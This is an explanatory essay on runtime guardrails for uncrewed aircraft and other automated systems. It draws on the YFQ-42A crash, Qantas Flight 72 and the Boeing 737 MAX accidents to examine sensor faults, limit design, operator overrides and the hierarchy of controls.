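On 6 April 2026, a General Atomics YFQ-42A prototype, an uncrewed jet built to fly alongside Air Force fighters, crashed shortly after take-off at the company's airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), which General Atomics released after a joint review with the Air Force, attributed the crash to the autopilot, which had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The autopilot is part of the flight autonomy and, as Air & Space Forces Magazine notes, separate from the software that the AI suppliers write. The fault was in the software that is supposed to keep the jet flying whatever commands the AI sends.

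### Errors in the trusted software

Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, reports that the company's standard autopilot has flown about 9.3 million hours on long-endurance drones that don't manoeuvre hard. The YFQ-42 needed a new autopilot that could turn sharply and pull several g without overstressing the airframe. By June 2026 the new autopilot had made only about 43 flights. Even 43 independent flights without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of nearly 7%, and the older autopilot's hours are little evidence of the new one's reliability because the two do different jobs.

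An autopilot of this type uses a mathematical model of the aircraft to calculate how far to move each control surface to produce the required motion, so it needs the right weight and balance. For example, if the centre of gravity of a 3,000-kilogram jet is 10 centimetres further back than the autopilot assumes, the lift in level flight produces an unexpected nose-up moment of about 2,900 newton-metres. A tail 4 metres behind the centre of gravity has to supply an extra 740 newtons to cancel it, and four times as much in a 4 g turn.

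The YFQ-42A's protective limits were in the same software. "To protect the aircraft, you put all the limits on the commands," the company's president, David Alexander, told Trimble. He said that scaling those commands with speed "gets really complicated". A limit that depends on weight will be wrong if the weight is wrong. Suppose that just after take-off, the illustrative jet's wings can produce at most 60,000 newtons of lift, which is enough for 2.0 g. If the autopilot used a mass of 2,700 kilograms, which is too low, it would calculate a limit of 2.3 g. It would accept a command for 2.2 g, and the wings would stall.

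It is not publicly known whether anything like this happened to the YFQ-42A. Accounts published up to June 2026 don't explain why the figures were wrong, how the error brought the aircraft down, or what the software fix changed. They also don't establish whether the limits contributed, by passing a bad command or blocking a good one. Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* reports that flights resumed on 20 May.

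Errors of this kind appear as a steady difference between the vehicle's expected and actual motion. An independent check can look for that difference before the vehicle leaves the ground. A 3,000-kilogram jet with 20,000 newtons of thrust accelerates along the runway at 6.7 metres per second squared, ignoring drag. If the autopilot predicts 7.4, its mass figure is probably too low, and separate software could stop the take-off. Acceleration would not reveal a misplaced centre of gravity, but scales under each wheel would measure both the mass and the centre of gravity.

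### Wrong measurements

Correct software can also do harm if a sensor gives it false readings. The best-documented cases come from airliners with no AI on board. A wing stalls if its angle of attack is too high, so when sensors falsely reported a high angle, the protective automation pushed the nose down.

#### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 carrying 315 people from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet when it suddenly pitched down, throwing almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the cause to one of the aircraft's three air data units, which was sending short bursts of false values. Its report, *In-flight upset* (2011), describes how these values got past software designed to reject them.

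The flight computers compared the three angle-of-attack readings 25 times a second, and normally used the average of the first two. They handled a suspicious reading as follows:

1. If the first or second reading differed too much from the middle one of the three, the computers ignored the current readings and kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
2. If the difference lasted more than a second, they rejected that air data unit for the rest of the flight.
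3. When the 1.2 seconds were over, they accepted the average of the current readings once, without comparing them.

One short spike did no harm, but if a second spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted it as valid. In Airbus's reconstruction of the first dive, the false reading was 50.6 degrees and the true one 2.3, so the computers used an angle of about 26 degrees. Two protective functions then moved the elevators together, one by 4 degrees and the other by 6. For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's pull on the sidestick had no effect.

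The middle reading would have been close to 2.3 degrees, and using it would have prevented the dive. The designers chose a different method, which created the gap, because two of the sensors were close together on the same side of the fuselage. Both could be wrong when the aircraft flew slightly sideways, and they would then outvote the correct one.

Redundancy didn't prevent the failure. Each flight computer had two channels that checked each other. Separate teams had written their software, but from the same specification, so both channels accepted the spike. A slight difference in the channels' timing eventually triggered a fault, and a second computer took over the elevators. It used the same algorithm and pitched the aircraft down again less than three minutes after the first dive.

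According to the ATSB, this was the only such event in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. Peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulations and tests had all missed the flaw. Airbus redesigned the algorithm afterwards.

The original design already had one good defence below 500 feet, where the stall protection acted only if the reading had stayed high for 2 seconds. A single faulty unit could not trigger it, because the computers would reject the false reading after 1 second. A delay like this filters out short spikes, but it also slows the response to a real stall, so the designer has to know how long a delay is safe.

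#### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard (Euronews, 2019). Its left angle-of-attack sensor was constantly reading about 21 degrees too high, so a delay would not have helped.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at high angles of attack. Boeing compensated partly by changing the aircraft's shape and partly with software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final account, explains that MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors on any flight. Nothing compared the two sensors' readings, so a wrong reading from one sensor made MCAS repeatedly push the nose down when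 the aircraft was not about to stall.

Boeing limited how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in a single activation, first to 0.6 degrees and then, after low-speed flight tests, to 2.5. But whenever a pilot trimmed the nose back up, MCAS reset and could act again five seconds later. The stabiliser had only 4.2 degrees of nose-down travel, so two uncorrected activations could use all of it. Boeing had not limited the total movement across activations, which is the same mistake as capping each of a satellite's burns but not their total.

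On 10 March 2019, MCAS acted on another false sensor reading, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed, killing 157 people. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) describes how American and French investigators criticised the Ethiopian report for blaming Boeing alone. The American NTSB concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor and knocked off its vane.

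According to the aviation news outlet AIN (2022), the NTSB also wanted the probable cause to include the crew's inadequate use of trim and thrust, though its proposed wording listed MCAS's response to the false readings first.

When two sensors differ by 21 degrees, the automation should stop acting on either, because the readings alone don't reveal which one is right. This works when doing nothing is safer than acting on bad data. A warehouse robot heading for an obstacle can't do this, since ignoring its sensors could cause a collision.

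For these cases, Or suggests testing a command against every state consistent with the measurements, and authorising it only if it is safe in all of them. At 1.0 metre per second, the robot described earlier needs 0.76 metres to stop. If it measures 0.9 metres of clear floor but the measurement could be off by 0.2 metres, it can rely on only 0.7 metres and has to slow to about 0.9 metres per second. The method fails if the actual error is larger than the assumed one, so an allowance of 2 degrees would not have helped with the sensor that was wrong by 21.

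A system can act on a false picture of the world and keep running normally, which Or calls a silent failure. The guardrail's log may then record a series of correct decisions, so engineers have to look for the error by comparing the guardrail's inputs with an independent source.

### Harm inside every limit

A limit that protects the airframe doesn't necessarily protect the people inside it. On Qantas 72, the two protective functions moved the elevators no further than their limits allowed, and the aircraft landed with minor damage. The injuries happened because people were loose in the cabin. At least 60 passengers were seated with their belts unfastened.

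The same gap explains how a weapon can pass every check and hit the wrong target, or how VISTA could lose airspeed while staying above its altitude floor and inside its geofence. A guardrail would record nothing unusual if a survey drone frightened a horse into throwing its rider while flying 30 metres above the ground, inside its area and within its permitted hours.

The guardrail can't detect that a rule is missing, so the operator has to rely on other evidence, such as complaints, near misses and damage. After each incident, the operator should check which existing limit, if any, ought to have prevented it. Some gaps can be closed with a new limit, such as a minimum distance from marked bridleways, but others involve judgements that no simple measurement can settle.

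It also helps to give the AI less power to begin with. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) argues that filtering at run time usually can't make a software agent safe if its designers gave it broad access to tools. For a vehicle, the equivalent is to remove equipment the mission doesn't need. A survey drone without a release mechanism can't drop a payload, even if its rules fail to forbid it.

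### Guardrails that people switch off

An overly cautious guardrail can reduce safety if it leads operators to switch it off. Suppose a guardrail stops 99% of dangerous commands while it is on, but intervenes so often that operators switch it off for a quarter of their flying hours. If dangerous commands are equally likely at any time, it stops only 74% of them overall. A less sensitive guardrail that stops 95% and stays on would protect the vehicle better. Operators can detect the problem by recording how long the guardrail is off and which limit people override most. They can then correct that limit.

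Making the guardrail impossible to switch off would be dangerous. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flying the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor stopped MCAS with two cutout switches and landed safely in Jakarta. The next day's crew never used the switches. Pulling back on the column normally stopped the electric trim, but Boeing had made this feature inactive whenever MCAS was running, so the pilots' most natural reaction no longer interrupted the automation.

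False alarms make such a decision harder. KNKT found that the stick shaker, a stall warning that vibrates the control column, ran continuously after Flight 610 took off, and its noise may have hidden the sound of the trim wheel turning. The crew also had warnings about airspeed and altitude, but no warning that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. A guardrail should show the operator that it has intervened, which measurement it acted on, and how to stop it.

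### Dependence and carelessness

A controller can come to depend on its guardrail during training. This happened in a simulated balancing experiment by Phan and colleagues, when networks learned from the guardrail's replacement commands. The experiment covered only one simple task, so it does not show how common such dependence is in aircraft.

Dependence on a guardrail is a problem even if the guardrail stays on. A drone that has always had a guardrail to brake for it may learn to fly at the fence at full speed. Every flight then depends on the guardrail working, because the drone has not learned to brake by itself. Developers can check for this dependence by running the controller in simulation with the guardrail disabled. Penalising guardrail interventions during training should discourage it, although too large a penalty could teach the drone to avoid the edges of its area altogether.

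Developers may also accept a worse AI because a guardrail checks its commands. If they add a guardrail that stops 99% of unsafe commands, then release a version of the AI that proposes 50 times as many, the number of unsafe commands that reach the vehicle falls only by half.

The MAX is a real case of designers relying too heavily on another protection, the crew. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", a category below "hazardous", partly because it assumed that pilots would quickly correct the trim. Because of that rating, Boeing didn't have to carry out two kinds of more rigorous failure analysis. Its simulator tests covered a stabilizer movement of 0.6 degrees but not 2.5, and it didn't test repeated activations.

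Boeing followed official guidance in assuming that a crew would respond within 3 seconds. Both Lion Air crews pulled back on the column quickly, but the crew that survived took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand the problem. On the accident flight, the force needed on the column reached 103 pounds, above the regulatory limit of 75. Designers should measure how people respond to the actual failure, with all its alarms, before counting on a person as the backup.

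### Whether "guardrail" is the right word

Around the start of 2025, the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy published a white paper on guardrails, describing them as a growing trend in discussions of the risks of AI models. The term can mislead people who take it literally. A roadside guardrail does nothing about a sharp bend, a worn tyre or a tired driver, and it acts only once the car has left its lane. Two older ideas from safety engineering, the hierarchy of controls and layers of protection, treat a guardrail as one of several measures a vehicle needs.

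The hierarchy of controls ranks safety measures by how little they rely on something working correctly at the moment of danger. For a drone that might fall on a crowd, the ranking would be:

1. Eliminate the hazard by choosing a route with nobody below.
2. Substitute something less dangerous, such as a 1-kilogram drone for a 10-kilogram one, which cuts the impact energy by 90% at the same speed.
3. Add engineering controls, such as a geofence or a parachute.
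4. Add administrative controls, such as training and procedures.
5. Give people protective equipment, such as helmets.

A guardrail is an engineering control, which ranks third in the hierarchy of controls, after elimination and substitution. A team that starts with the guardrail may never ask whether, for example, a drone needs to fly over a crowd.

The idea of layers of protection comes from industries such as chemicals, where a plant has a sound basic design, a control system, alarms, an automatic shutdown, relief valves and an emergency plan. Each layer should still work when the one before it fails. A guardrail is one such layer, and it adds less protection the more it shares with the others, because they can then fail together.

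Defenders of runtime assurance can answer that their guardrails do more than roadside barriers, which act only when a car hits them. A safety filter acts while the vehicle can still avoid harm. In the ideal filter that Pandya and colleagues define, the monitor correctly determines whether each action would leave a way to recover, so the filter prevents every violation and otherwise does not interfere with the controller. NASA's proof of the Simplex scheme gives a similar guarantee if its conditions hold.

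This answer doesn't apply to everything called a guardrail. Ramnauth and colleagues say the layered checks around language models "rarely guarantee safety" because most are heuristic and have no proof of what they cover. For that reason, they look to robotics for enforceable limits. The word "guardrail" is therefore most misleading for learned checks on meaning, and less so for a geofence with a proven stopping distance.

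The accidents test the answer where it is strongest, in conventional software with specified limits.

| Accident | Assumption that failed | What limited the harm, or could have |
|---|---|---|
| YFQ-42A | The autopilot has the right weight and centre of gravity | Nobody was aboard |
| Qantas 72 | A false reading will be over after 1.2 seconds | Fastened seat belts |
| Lion Air 610 | The sensor is right, or the crew will respond in time | A comparison of both sensors, or a limit on MCAS's total movement |

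Qantas 72 gives the defenders some support. If engineers had tried to prove that no single faulty unit could make the computers accept an angle far from the true one, the proof would have failed, and the search for a counterexample could have produced two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Stating the guarantee precisely might have exposed a flaw that years of reviews and tests had missed.

The 737 MAX is harder to explain this way. Boeing had stated its assumption about the crew, which agreed with official guidance but was wrong. A guarantee that depends on a false assumption is still logically valid, but it protects nobody. The design relied on the crew following a procedure to correct software that could act on a false reading from a single sensor. Procedures rank near the bottom of the hierarchy of controls, so working through the hierarchy could have exposed this weakness earlier.

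The YFQ-42A crash also supports eliminating hazards first. Colonel Helfrich defended the programme's choice to accept risk in testing rather than in operations, which led to the loss of one aircraft. There were no injuries because the jet carried no pilot and came down at a company airfield in the desert, away from anyone a failed guardrail might have harmed, and not because of any limit in the autopilot.
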